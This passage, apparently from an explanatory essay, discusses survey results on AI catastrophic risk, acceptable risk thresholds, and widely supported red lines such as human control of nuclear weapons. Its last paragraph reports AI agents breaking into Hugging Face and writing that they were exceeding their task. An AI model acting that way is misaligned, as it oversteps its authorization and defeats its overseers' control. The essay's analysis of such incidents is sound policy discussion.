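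The answers on policy suggest that many respondents reason this way. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Support was much stronger for measures that would also bind other countries, with 61 percent in favour of arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent against. But respondents seem to doubt that such agreements would work, since they rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

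The AI experts in the Delphi study weren't asked for a limit on acceptable risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems of risk management would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This limit is unclear because "catastrophe" covers very different harms. It is surely right for a million deaths, but less obviously right for $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy, since societies tolerate some activities with costs on that scale.

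A numerical limit is also of little use unless experts agree on the probability. In Compton's case, physicists could calculate whether a nuclear reaction would spread through the air. For AI, the estimates in these surveys differ so widely that almost any limit between 1 and 20 percent would be above some experts' estimates and below others'.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Respondents agreed about these far more than about probabilities:

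| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96 percent |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89 percent |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70 percent |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent |
| No lethal force without human authorization | 56 percent |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52 percent |

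A network defender would find these rules familiar because they work like access controls. An inspector can check whether a person has to approve a launch without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The rules are easiest to support when they give up very little, as with keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. A ban on autonomous cyber operations is harder to support because it might leave people trying to stop an attack that moves faster than they can respond.

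Red lines share the weakness Yudkowsky saw in any list of forbidden abilities, and they also work only if the system obeys them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding their task. A rule against autonomous cyber operations would have barred OpenAI from ordering such an attack, but OpenAI never ordered one. To prevent it, the company would have needed barriers that the agents could not get around.
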